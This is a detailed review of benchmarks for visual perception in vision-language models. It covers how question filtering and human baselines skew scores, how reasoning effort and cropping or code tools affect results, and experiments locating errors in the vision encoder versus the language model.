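The share of bad labels among questions that every model misses probably depends on how good models are at the task. Models recognize common objects very well, so when they all contradict a label about an object, the label is usually wrong. They are much worse at counting crowds, so if they all disagree with the labeled count, the models are more likely to be wrong than the label.

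In an earlier round of results, all eight models failed 461 HumanSightBench questions on all three tries, including 61.8% of the counting questions. If 27.8% of the 461 were faulty, the rate in the audit by Yuan and colleagues, removing them would raise GPT-6 Astra's score by about three points. If instead 17.8% of all the questions were faulty and GPT-6 Astra had failed every one of them, its score on the rest would still be only about 80%. This second assumption is probably too harsh on the benchmark, since three people had to reach the reference answer independently.

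### Who the people are and how long they get

The human baseline can also make a test unfair. HumanVQA audited the papers behind 101 image benchmarks and found that 52 report no human score. Another 28 give a score without saying how many people took the test. Only one paper states a time limit, and only one gives the screen resolution.

To find out how much such details matter, the researchers had 120 people answer 960 questions from ten benchmarks, with each question reduced to two options. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question before or after seeing it. Accuracy was 66.9% for people who saw the image briefly and then read the question, and 81.0% for those who read the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark, the difference was 24 points.

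Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat people who got a brief look, but only six beat people who could take their time. Whether a model is "better than people" can therefore depend on how long the people could look, which most papers don't report.

The researchers also compared their results with three published human scores. On Winoground, people who could take their time came within two points of the published figure. On MMVP, a test built around pairs of similar images, they scored 82.5%, against a published 95.7%. The comparison is rough because the researchers used 96 questions per benchmark and a different answer format. Still, the published MMVP score counts a success only when a person gets both questions of a pair right, which should have made it lower than the researchers' score.

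HumanVQA recommends letting people read the question first and look at the image for as long as they like, because this condition comes closest to how models take these tests. For tests that depend on small details, it also recommends letting people zoom in. HumanSightBench does both, except that it sets a 60-second limit.

Filtering also inflates human scores. Suppose adults answer half of the candidate questions correctly 98% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, so they average 84%. If a question is kept only when three adults all answer it correctly, about 94% of the easier half survives (0.98³) but only about 34% of the harder half (0.70³). Other adults who then took the filtered test would score about 91%, while the three who chose the questions would have a perfect score by definition. If the test also removes questions that models answered correctly, which lowers model scores,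 it exaggerates the gap between people and models from both sides.

Su and colleagues avoid part of this problem by not presenting their reviewers' answers as a human score. Google's human score of 90.8% comes from the same answers that decided which questions stayed, so other people would probably score somewhat lower. The adults who took BabyVision, the set of children's puzzles, had no part in choosing its questions.

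### Conclusions that survive selection

Large differences between models on the same questions usually remain after filtering. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 28 points on HumanSightBench, and both received the original images. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had helped screen the questions and GPT-6 Astra had not, the penalties Li measured would account for only a few of those points. The 1.7-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen-3.8-Max is small enough that an undisclosed screening panel could have produced it.

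Rankings become unreliable when a filter leaves most models close to guessing. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four text benchmarks with one model at a time. On one benchmark, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The order of the models changed with the choice of filter model, and models built on the same base as the filter model did especially badly. The filter also kept disproportionately many questions on which human annotators disagreed.

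Li found the same boundary in newer data. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with easy questions removed using a panel of eight models. On the original questions that remained, 261 of 2,775 pairs of models switched order, while a random selection of questions would have switched at most 39. Among models that scored clearly above chance, only 7 of 595 pairs switched order, no more than a random selection would produce.

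Filtered tests also still show roughly which skills a model is strong or weak in. All eight models did worst on the HumanSightBench category that contains counting, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored above 80% at telling fine details apart and at recognizing shapes and charts. This agrees with the results of Google's exam, where miscounts were also among the most common errors. But filtering tends to shrink the differences between skills, because it removes the most questions where models are strong. The saturation filter removed three quarters of CountBench's remaining questions but none from ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles. A 50-point gap between two skills on a filtered test is therefore good evidence that one is weaker, while a five-point gap could come from the filter.

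The tests don't show how large the gap between models and people is in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% doesn't mean that it fails a third of the simple visual questions people ask it, and the 98.0% from Google's exam doesn't mean that it fails only one in fifty. HumanVQA gives some idea of how rare shared failures are among questions that weren't chosen for being hard for current models. Its participants answered 518 questions correctly when they could take their time, and only two of those were answered wrongly by nine or more of the 11 strongest models that read image and question together. The questions had only two options, which made them easier to guess, but two in 518 is still only about 0.4%, compared with the 16% of HumanSightBench's questions that no model solved.

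## Whether newer models, longer reasoning and image tools close the gap

The gap between models and people is shrinking fast on old tests, whose questions don't change. But models keep scoring low on new tests when they first come out, so the evidence is mixed. Developers can also help an existing model by letting it reason for longer or by giving it tools that enlarge or measure parts of the image.

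### Newer models on older tests

BabyVision, the set of children's picture puzzles, has the clearest record. Gemini 3 Pro led in January 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen team has since published scores for several other models. The team tested two of them with and without "CI", presumably a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs on the image. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | Without code | With code |
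|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (January 2026) | 49.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| Adults | 94.1 | – |

The score more than doubled in under four months without a larger model. Qwen released Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August, and both have 27 billion parameters. Even without code, Qwen3.8-27B beats the January leader by 16 points. Anyone can download Qwen3.8-27B; the best downloadable model in January scored 22.2%.

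Qwen3.8-27B makes about half as many errors on BabyVision as Qwen3.6-27B did (34.3% against 71.1%), but it improved much less on two other visual tests. Errors fell only from 15.9% to 14.1% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, and from 37.5% to 34.5% on ERQA, which tests the visual judgment a robot would need. Qwen may have trained its models on puzzles like BabyVision's, which developers have been able to study since January, or skills such as following a line through a tangle may matter little for questions about photos. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as low on BabyVision as Claude Opus 4.5 had (14.2%), so a newer version of a model doesn't always do better on these puzzles.

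Humanity's First Exam is harder to train for, because Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions from scratch and have published only 112 of the 544. Its scores also rose quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 30.5% of the vision families on all 16 tries and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62.4%, while GPT-6 Astra passed 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 90.2%. None of these four models was on the trial panels used to select the questions, so the selection doesn't explain why the older ones did worse. These gains are better evidence than the BabyVision scores that the models' vision is improving.

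Models have also improved at reading screenshots. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model must find the right button or field in a detailed screenshot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got 92.7% of these right without tools, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about two thirds fewer errors.

### New tests that start low

In *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (July 2026) tried to measure perception separately from the other abilities that benchmarks test. They examined leading models' answers to 42 existing benchmarks and found the first mistake in each wrong answer. If a model misread a bar in a chart and then calculated correctly from the wrong number, for example, they counted the error as one of perception. They used these errors to list ten basic visual abilities, then wrote 3,000 short-answer questions that each test one of them.

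None of the 16 leading models tested reached 60%. On average, the models did worst on questions about hallucination, or reporting things the picture doesn't show. Models with similar overall scores had very different strengths and weaknesses, so a model's overall score is little help in predicting which visual errors it will make.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* tests whether models can infer what a photo or video clip only implies, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why a person stops running after a bus. Reviewers removed any question that an enlarged crop of the picture would immediately answer, along with those on which people disagreed, and kept 522 of the 3,466 that annotators had written. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion on a list.

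Twenty people got 93.1% of the tasks right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. The people were unsure about 63 of the tasks but still answered 85.7% of those correctly. Nearly all the models did worse on videos than on photos, but even on photos alone GPT-6 Astra scored only 55.6%, compared with 94.1% for people.

The team sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause and attributed 53% to perception, even though the reviewers had excluded questions that tested only perception. In these failures, the model misidentified a person or object, misjudged its orientation or size, or took two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space. Another 41% were wrong inferences about what the picture doesn't show, and 5% were faulty logic. The 41% includes cases where a model missed a decisive visual cue, which make up 21% of all failures. If these also count as perception failures,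 the perception share rises to about 74%, almost the same as the 73% in Google's exam, though the two teams defined their categories differently.

The models also tended to fail alike. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

### Why new tests stay hard

Newer models are also improving on the new tests, but more slowly. The table compares single-try scores, in percent. The human score on Humanity's First Exam covers only the 136 seed questions.

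| Model | Humanity's First Exam | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.3 | 30.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2 | 30.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 53.6 |
| People | 90.8 | 93.1 |

From Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5.5, errors on Google's exam fell by more than two thirds. That somewhat overstates the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.8 was on the panel that screened the question variants. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, errors fell by a little more than a quarter. At that pace, closing the gap there would take several more generations of models.

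Choosing questions that current models get wrong lowers a test's initial scores and can hide progress from one test to the next. Suppose models fail 8% of all simple questions in spring and 4% in autumn, and in each season a team builds a test mostly from the failures. Models could initially score 50% on both tests, even though their error rate had halved. PerceptionBench could have this problem, since Lin and colleagues chose its ten abilities by studying where leading models had failed.

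*Humanity's Sixth Sense* is less open to the criticism that its questions were selected because models fail them. Its reviewers dropped questions that were ambiguous or required only sharp eyesight, and no review rule excluded questions because a model had solved them. The annotators may still have had models' weaknesses in mind when they wrote the questions. But the low scores probably come mainly from the type of question, which combines reading a scene with everyday knowledge of cars, people and motion.

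Scores on old tests can saturate because models see better or because developers train on similar questions, so saturation shows only that models can now answer that type of question. A low first score on a new test shows that people can still find simple questions that models get wrong.

### Longer reasoning

Most current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model may write to itself before it answers. Kelly and colleagues ran each of their 18 models at low effort and at the highest effort they tested for that model. The table shows how many percentage points the higher setting added, on average, to the share of families passed on all 16 tries.

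| Type of question | Gain from higher effort (points) |
|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 29.7 |
| Following strict rules about the answer | 28.5 |
| Tracking positions through a series of moves | 18.7 |
| Judging spatial relations | 13.1 |
| Reading text in images | 5.7 |
| Reading charts | 5.0 |
| Naming colors | 4.9 |
| Interpreting arrows and pointers | 2.0 |
| Counting objects | 1.9 |

Overall, higher effort added about 23 points on mathematical and rule-following questions and about four on visual ones. The contrast was clearest for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which wrote about 6,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per question at high effort and 29 at low effort. Its score on mathematical and rule-following questions was 97.5% at high effort and 55.1% at low effort, while its score on visual questions was 69.9% at high effort and 66.8% at low effort.

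Part of the reason is probably that the vision encoder usually converts the picture into vectors only once. A model that reasons for longer still works from the same vectors, so it can correct a logical error more easily than it can recover a detail they don't contain.

Eight of the 18 models did worse on the visual questions at higher effort. Most of the drops were small enough to be noise, since the exam has only 51 vision families, but the largest was not. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's pass rate on these questions fell from 62.1% at low effort to 47.9% at the highest, although it wrote 23 times as much.

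Some reasoning does help, however. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 14.9% of the vision families with no reasoning, 30.5% with about 1,000 tokens, and 29.2% with about 3,500. Some of the weaker models kept gaining with more reasoning, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which rose from 5.4% to 26.1%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, went from 83.7% to 90.2%, using only about 200 tokens at its highest setting.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports a similar pattern. Higher reasoning effort usually raised overall scores, but not scores on every type of question. On questions about what had happened before the scene, GPT-6 Astra scored 64% at high effort, 50% one level higher, and 56% at maximum effort. The 11 question types average fewer than 50 questions each, so a 14-point drop is only six or seven questions. Raising the number of video frames from 10 to 500 had a clearer effect, increasing GPT-6 Astra's score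 on the video tasks by 17.9 points.

A model can also use more computation on a picture without writing more text. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to three small, openly available models. A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, and some layers draw on the image vectors more than others. For each piece of the answer, the method finds the group of neighboring layers that draws on the image most and runs the vectors through that group a second time.

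The gains were small. On the image-pair test MMVP, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 79.0% to 82.3%, and InternVL3.5-14B did not improve. Repeating a random group of layers from the same region worked nearly as well, and slightly better for Qwen3-VL-8B on one general benchmark. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the extra computation rather than from a second look at the image.

### Cropping, zooming and code

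With image tools, a model can select part of a picture, which the software crops, enlarges and sends through the vision encoder as a new image. For example, a sign 42 pixels square covers 3 × 3 = 9 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Enlarged four times along each side, it covers 12 × 12 = 144, so the language model receives 16 times as many vectors for it. If the software had shrunk the original picture, cropping from the full-size version also restores lost detail.

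A model with a cropping tool also has to know where to look. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to use a cropping tool up to three times per question. They trained only on screenshots and left the vision encoder unchanged. The models first learned to imitate a larger model's crops, then earned rewards for finding the right spot and for choosing crops that closed in on it.

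On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B rose from about 69% before training to 75.0% after imitation and 81.2% after the second stage. The second stage also raised its score on PerceptionBench, which doesn't consist of screenshots, by 7.1 points, and the other model's by 3.0. But when the researchers rewarded only a correct final answer, scores rose on screenshots and fell on PerceptionBench. The models had to learn a good way of inspecting pictures for the skill to carry over.

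Besides enlarging an image, code can compare the colors of two rings exactly or measure the lengths of two lines, as the 2025 paper on the clinical vision tests suggested. On BabyVision, running code raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B by 19.9 points, from 65.7% to 85.6%, but that of Qwen3.7-Plus by only 5.7, although the two were almost level without it. The adults scored 94.1% without code, so 65.7% is the better figure for judging what the model itself can see, while 85.6% is fine for a user who only wants the right answer.

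*Humanity's Sixth Sense* gives the most detailed evidence on which failures tools fix. It tested models in two agent programs, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model work in many steps and inspect the picture repeatedly. On a subset of 388 tasks, Claude Code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. Codex raised the two OpenAI models' scores by 4.9 and 7.5 points. The table shows how many failures each of the most common causes produced across all four models.

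| What went wrong | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a decisive cue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misjudged which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Mistook an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 |
| All failures | 944 | 759 |

The gains with Claude Code came with much more reasoning. The models wrote more than 42,000 tokens of it per task, at least 12 times as much as without Claude Code, and typically took 57 to 72 steps. Some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning, although higher effort alone had mixed results on these tasks. More steps could also do harm, as some runs started with a correct reading of the picture and abandoned it after further reasoning. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, with a median of 81 steps against 67.

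Tools fixed almost none of the depth errors. The paper attributes this to the fact that zooming into a flat picture cannot recover the third dimension. This explanation is incomplete, because people correctly answered 94.9% of the physical and spatial questions from the same pictures. The pictures must contain depth cues, such as shadows and the relative sizes of familiar objects, and enlarging one part can cut those cues out of view. The best combination of model and tools, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, reached 59.3%.

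## Where in the model the errors arise

Zooming in on an image can correct a model's error without showing what caused it. The vision encoder may have lost the decisive detail, or it may have kept the detail but the language model didn't use it. The model may also have used the detail and still given the answer that its training made likely, or it may have reasoned in words about a shape that is hard to describe in words. Each explanation has support from at least one experiment and calls for a different fix.

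### Details the encoder drops

Many open vision-language models of 2023 used a vision encoder from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. This training moves a picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. If "a dog on a lawn" fits two photos equally well, the training does little to make the encoder record that the dog faces left in one and right in the other.

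To find pictures that CLIP confuses, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, compared its vectors with those of DINOv2, an encoder whose training used pictures without any captions. They measured how alike two vectors *u* and *v* are by their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. In each pair, CLIP's vectors for the two pictures were almost identical, even though DINOv2's were clearly different.

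The researchers then inspected the pairs and wrote simple questions about the differences they saw, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. These questions make up MMVP, the test of image pairs, which has 300 questions on 150 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing gives 25%. People scored 95.7%, more than 50 points above GPT-4V. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing.

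Scores below the level of guessing fit the explanation well. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for both pictures in a pair, the language model will tend to give the same answer for both, which is right for only one of them. It would then fail almost every pair, while random guessing would get both answers right in one pair out of four.

Tong and colleagues also tested ten CLIP-type encoders without a language model, by having them match pictures to short descriptions. The test covered nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. The original CLIP encoder matched 19.3% of the pairs, and the best encoder matched 39.3%. An encoder with about 12 times as many parameters as the original reached 33.3%. Larger encoders did clearly better on only two patterns, color and the state of an object. Larger input pictures didn't help either. One encoder's score fell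 from 39.3% to 34.8% when the picture width rose from 224 to 378 pixels.

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two open models with CLIP encoders, did badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. But that correlation is based on only nine patterns, and a pattern such as orientation may be hard for any system that learned from captions. Changing the encoder is a better test of whether the encoder causes the errors. In LLaVA, the team replaced CLIP's vectors with a weighted average of CLIP's and DINOv2's vectors. MMVP scores rose as DINOv2's share grew to 75%, but the model became worse at following instructions, and much worse at 87.5%. When the team placed the two encoders' vectors side by side instead of averaging them, MMVP scores improved without making the model worse at following instructions.

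The language model and the training procedure were the same each time, so the gain must have come from the encoder. MMVP favors DINOv2, however, because the team selected only pairs that DINOv2 could tell apart, which excluded any pair that confused both encoders.

The size of the encoder's patches may also matter. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) uses computer-generated pictures for 12 tasks modeled on psychologists' tests of visual perception. Fifteen people answered 95.83% correctly, while none of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 averaged more than 56% on either the flat drawings or the 3D scenes. In one task, a model must pick the matching group of shapes from four options, three of them slightly altered. Kanade and Ganu shrank the shapes from several times the width of a 14-pixel patch to about the width of one, and accuracy fell markedly as they approached that size.

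The encoder could keep everything in a patch, since the patch's 588 numbers would fit into a vector of 1,024. What it keeps depends on its training, and the captions it trains on rarely mention the exact outline of a shape 14 pixels wide.

### Details the language model doesn't use

The encoder's vectors might contain the answer even when the full model gets the question wrong. Researchers can check this by training a simple classifier on the vectors alone and comparing it with the full model on the same pictures. If the classifier succeeds and the model fails, the fault lies after the encoder. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* cites two earlier studies as suggesting that some perceptual errors start in the language model, even when the encoder's output is adequate. The 2025 version of the BlindTest paper on overlapping shapes is subtitled "Failing to translate detailed visual features into words",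 which also locates the fault after the encoder.

Experiments with wording support this explanation. In the usual design, the encoder processes the picture without the question, so it produces the same vectors whatever the user asks. In TableTest, Llama 3.2 nearly always told left from right under one wording and usually failed under another, and the encoder can't have caused that difference. In one small model, running some of the language model's layers a second time, with the encoder unchanged, also raised the MMVP score slightly. The vectors evidently held a little more information than the model had extracted on the first pass.

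Kanade and Ganu looked for the cause in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each image vector contributes to the next word. Typically about 10% of the attention went to the objects the question was about. For an object that covers 5% of the picture, 10% is twice the share it would get if the model spread its attention evenly.

If models mostly attend to the wrong place, telling them where to look should help. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) asked models how one object in a picture differs from the others, for example in color, size or orientation. In one version the question gave the object's coordinates, and in another a red box marked it in the picture. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed and wrongly named differences.

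| Model and pictures | No hint | Coordinates | Red box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, photos | 47.6 | 47.3 | 42.6 |
| Claude Sonnet, photos | 48.2 | 51.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o, computer-made grids | 89.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet, computer-made grids | 86.7 | 90.3 | 87.7 |

The hints helped Claude a little on the photos and didn't help GPT-4o, so finding the right object was not the main difficulty. Both models did well on the grids, where the odd object differs in only one way. Objects in the photos often differ in several ways, and people may disagree about which differences to list, so poor perception doesn't fully explain the lower scores on the photos.

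### Expectations that override the image

A model that has learned what an object normally looks like may report the normal version even when the image shows something different. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this with altered images of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. Across seven areas, including animals, logos, chess and optical illusions, leading models of the time answered only 17.05% of the counting questions correctly on average.

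Bayes' rule shows how this can happen to a model whose encoder works:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose a model treats three stripes as 99 times as likely as four on a sports shoe, and is shown a shoe with four stripes. If the visual evidence favors four by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 99 to 20 for three, and the model gives this wrong answer a probability of about 83%. If the image shows only the stripes, the model's prior odds for three may fall to 10 to 1, and the same visual evidence then favors four by 2 to 1.

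Removing the backgrounds from the pictures raised accuracy by 21.09 points, nearly doubling it. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background triggers the expected answer. But a picture without a background is also less cluttered, so some of the gain may have come from the models seeing the stripes better. Accuracy also rose, to about 40%, as the models wrote more reasoning, then fell when they wrote even more.

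*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found the same pattern with classic visual illusions. When an edit to the image reversed the correct answer, many models kept their old one. Besides expectation, the paper attributes this to low image resolution, weak connections between the image and the text, encoder vectors that mix several properties, and training that never requires a model to change its answer when the picture changes.

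A model's expectations from general knowledge can't explain its errors on questions that have no expected answer, such as how many blocks are in a particular stack in a BabyVision puzzle. In Humanity's First Exam, too, few of the wrong answers came from models answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked.

### Answers that are hard to put into words

Chen and colleagues, who made BabyVision, think that models lose whatever language can't express. If so, a model should do better when it can draw its answer. They adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the original picture, for example by circling the odd one out or tracing a route through a maze. Gemini 3 Flash compared each drawing with a solution drawn by a person. The table shows the percentage of drawings that were correct.

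| Image generator | All puzzles | Telling similar things apart | Following lines and paths | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 18.3 | 24.5 | 6.7 | 0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 9.8 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (Alibaba) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |

All three also scored zero on the tangled lines. People who graded a full set of Nano Banana Pro's drawings accepted 26.8% of them, so the 18.3% figure may be somewhat too low. Even so, the explanation predicts that drawing should help most with mazes and tangles, which are the hardest to describe, and the generators failed every one of them.

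The experiment doesn't refute the explanation, because drawing a whole route correctly is harder than naming where it ends, and image generators are different systems with their own weaknesses. Chen and colleagues find it promising that some generators, including OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, drew lines along the paths as a person would, though with errors.

Kanade and Ganu offer better evidence that reasoning in words can make models worse at some visual tasks. They asked models either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. Step-by-step reasoning helped on tasks whose pictures are easy to describe, such as reading letters or giving positions in a grid. It often hurt when the model had to match or complete whole shapes. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored higher than GPT-4o on the letters (53.7% to 32.4%) but lower on matching shapes (66.3% to 74.9%).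 The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The same researchers also had models rewrite a picture as drawing code before answering. Code can give a shape's exact position and angle, so it should avoid the vagueness of ordinary language. The models mostly did no better this way, and often did worse, because the code contained wrong shapes, directions and alignments. Those mistakes must have a cause other than a lack of words to describe the picture.

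### Training one part at a time

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of a particular task. Researchers can use it to locate a fault by freezing some parts of the model and training only the rest.

*Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 models on a benchmark called the Turing Eye Test. It has four kinds of picture: words hidden in a landscape, characters bent in three dimensions, characters made of colored dots as in a test for color blindness, and Chinese characters merged into one another. Each model had 32 tries at each picture. Even when one correct try counted as solving a picture, no model solved more than 5% of any kind. Three worked examples in the prompt barely helped.

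They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on three of the four kinds. The table gives its accuracy on a single try, in percent, by which part the training changed. The projection is the layer that converts the encoder's vectors into input for the language model.

| Part that changed | Hidden words | 3D characters | Dot characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
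| Projection only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Vision encoder and projection | 82.0 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Whole model | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the encoder. The success of encoder training supports this but does not prove it, because training can also teach the encoder to present information in a form the language model already handles. A change to the encoder could therefore compensate for a fault in the language model.

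The failure of language-model training is stronger evidence. If the original vectors had contained the hidden word in a usable form, training on examples should have taught the language model to find it. The language model didn't improve, which suggests that for these pictures the encoder had lost the word or made it too hard to extract. The team's heat maps, which estimate which parts of a picture influence a network most, support this explanation. In most of the tasks, the encoder concentrated on regions outside the characters or on fragments of them. The patterns were much the same for language models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, so a bigger language model didn't make up for the encoder's failure.

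The result doesn't extend to all pictures. When Gao and colleagues repeated the training on three established datasets of scanned text, geometry and simple 3D scenes, all the versions learned about equally well, including those with a frozen encoder, so the encoder's vectors already contained what the language model needed. The Turing Eye Test is therefore strong evidence about pictures that differ greatly from the encoder's training data, but weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

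*HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested similar dot pictures on a much larger scale, generating 83,850 pictures that each showed two characters made of colored dots. The models also saw the same characters in plain white on black. GPT-4.1 read every plain two-digit number correctly but only 33.6% of the dotted ones, the best dotted score among nine models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also read every plain number correctly but only 0.4% of the dotted ones. On mixed letters and digits, the best score with dots was 3.0%.

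Sixteen people scored 99.4% on the dotted numbers and 93.3% on the mixed characters. ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier that is tiny by current standards, scored 96.5% and 94.5% after training on 2,000 of the pictures. Its scores, like those of the single-task networks that solved parts of BLINK, show that a neural network can find the answers in the pictures. They don't show which part of a vision-language model fails, and ResNet-50 was trained on the task while the large models were not.

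Grover and colleagues also fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Gemma 3 4B, on the dotted pictures. It still scored 0% on them, and its accuracy on the plain characters fell from 80% to 0%. It had learned to write two plausible characters whatever the picture showed. Too little training is a likelier reason for this failure than the deep architectural limitation that the researchers infer. Gemma went through 500 examples three times, or 1,500 in all, while ResNet-50 went through 2,000 examples 30 times, or 60,000. Gao and colleagues also taught a model of the same general design as Gemma to read dot characters.

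Other training experiments had more modest results. Kanade and Ganu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 67,000 new pictures like those in their benchmark, and its average rose only from 40.91% to 51.75%. *TurtleAI* (2026) reports training Mistral's open model Pixtral-12B to write programs that reproduce line drawings. With the encoder frozen, the model solved 10.78% of the problems in one test set. Training the encoder too raised this to 17.65%. In another set, the gain was only from 8.38% to 9.96%. The encoder was part of the problem, but most of the failures remained. Some of these may not be visual, because the task also requires writing a correct program.

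Chen and colleagues tried to train the skills that BabyVision tests. They collected 1,400 new puzzles of the same kinds and rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B for correct answers. The model's overall BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score for completing flat patterns rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its score for following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly encourages longer and better organized written reasoning, which is least useful for tracing a line.

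The reward may also have been too crude, because it depended only on the final answer. A model that guessed the right bin got the same reward as one that followed the line. Rewarding only the final answer also failed to improve general perception in the cropping experiments on screenshots. Making the model bigger helped little within the same family, where a version with 235 billion parameters scored 22.2% and one with 4 billion scored 14.6%. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% without code, so developers have since found some way to train a model of moderate size for these puzzles. The scores don't show whether they changed the encoder, the language model or the training pictures.

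### Fine detail and overall shape

The loss of fine detail in encoders cannot explain every error, because larger pictures sometimes reduce accuracy. Grover and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the same 100 dotted numbers at several sizes, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 49% when the width shrank from 900 pixels to 300. GPT-4.1 mini improved from 18% to 39%. Two weaker models stayed near zero at every size.

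Grover and colleagues compare shrinking a picture to squinting. Shrinking blends neighboring dots, so the noise between them fades and the digit stands out. Gao and colleagues found that shrinking also helped most models read words hidden in landscapes. Blurring the pictures without shrinking them helped less, which suggests that the number of patches matters too. With patches 14 pixels wide, a digit 420 pixels across spans 30 patches, but at a third of the size it spans 10, so the model has fewer pieces to put together.

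*SemVink* (2025), which also used pictures with hidden content, reports that the models attended mainly to background details when the pictures were full size. In one example, a model recognized the hidden content when it spanned 6 or 10 consecutive image vectors but not when it spanned 666. Models therefore need a picture enlarged to read a distant sign and shrunk to see a face made of trees, while a person switches between the two without being told.

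The weakness with overall shape seems to be common in networks that recognize images. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 such networks in an *iScience* study, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some were filled with many small copies of an object, which keeps its details but destroys its outline. No network matched the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever only the silhouette could identify the object.

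This seems to conflict with the clinical tests of 2024, in which GPT-4o and two other models recognized silhouettes about as well as people do. But those tests used different pictures and different systems. A vision-language model has usually learned from far more pictures than an ordinary image classifier, and its language model may be able to guess an animal from a rough outline. The *iScience* study is therefore good evidence about how image networks tend to work, but it doesn't show that current vision-language models fail on silhouettes.

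### Several causes at once

When a model gets a question about a picture wrong, either the encoder lost the information needed to answer it or the rest of the model failed to use what the encoder kept. Only one of these can be true for a given question and picture, but both can be common across many pictures. The hidden words in the Turing Eye Test are a plausible case of the first, and the left and right positions that Llama 3.2 could report under one wording but not another are a plausible case of the second.

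The model's expectations can make either fault worse. In the striped shoe example, the evidence from the image favored four stripes by 20 to 1. If the encoder recorded the fourth stripe only faintly, that ratio might fall to 2 to 1, and the model would answer "three" about 98% of the time. A better encoder would then reduce errors that look like prejudice, even if the model's expectations stayed the same.

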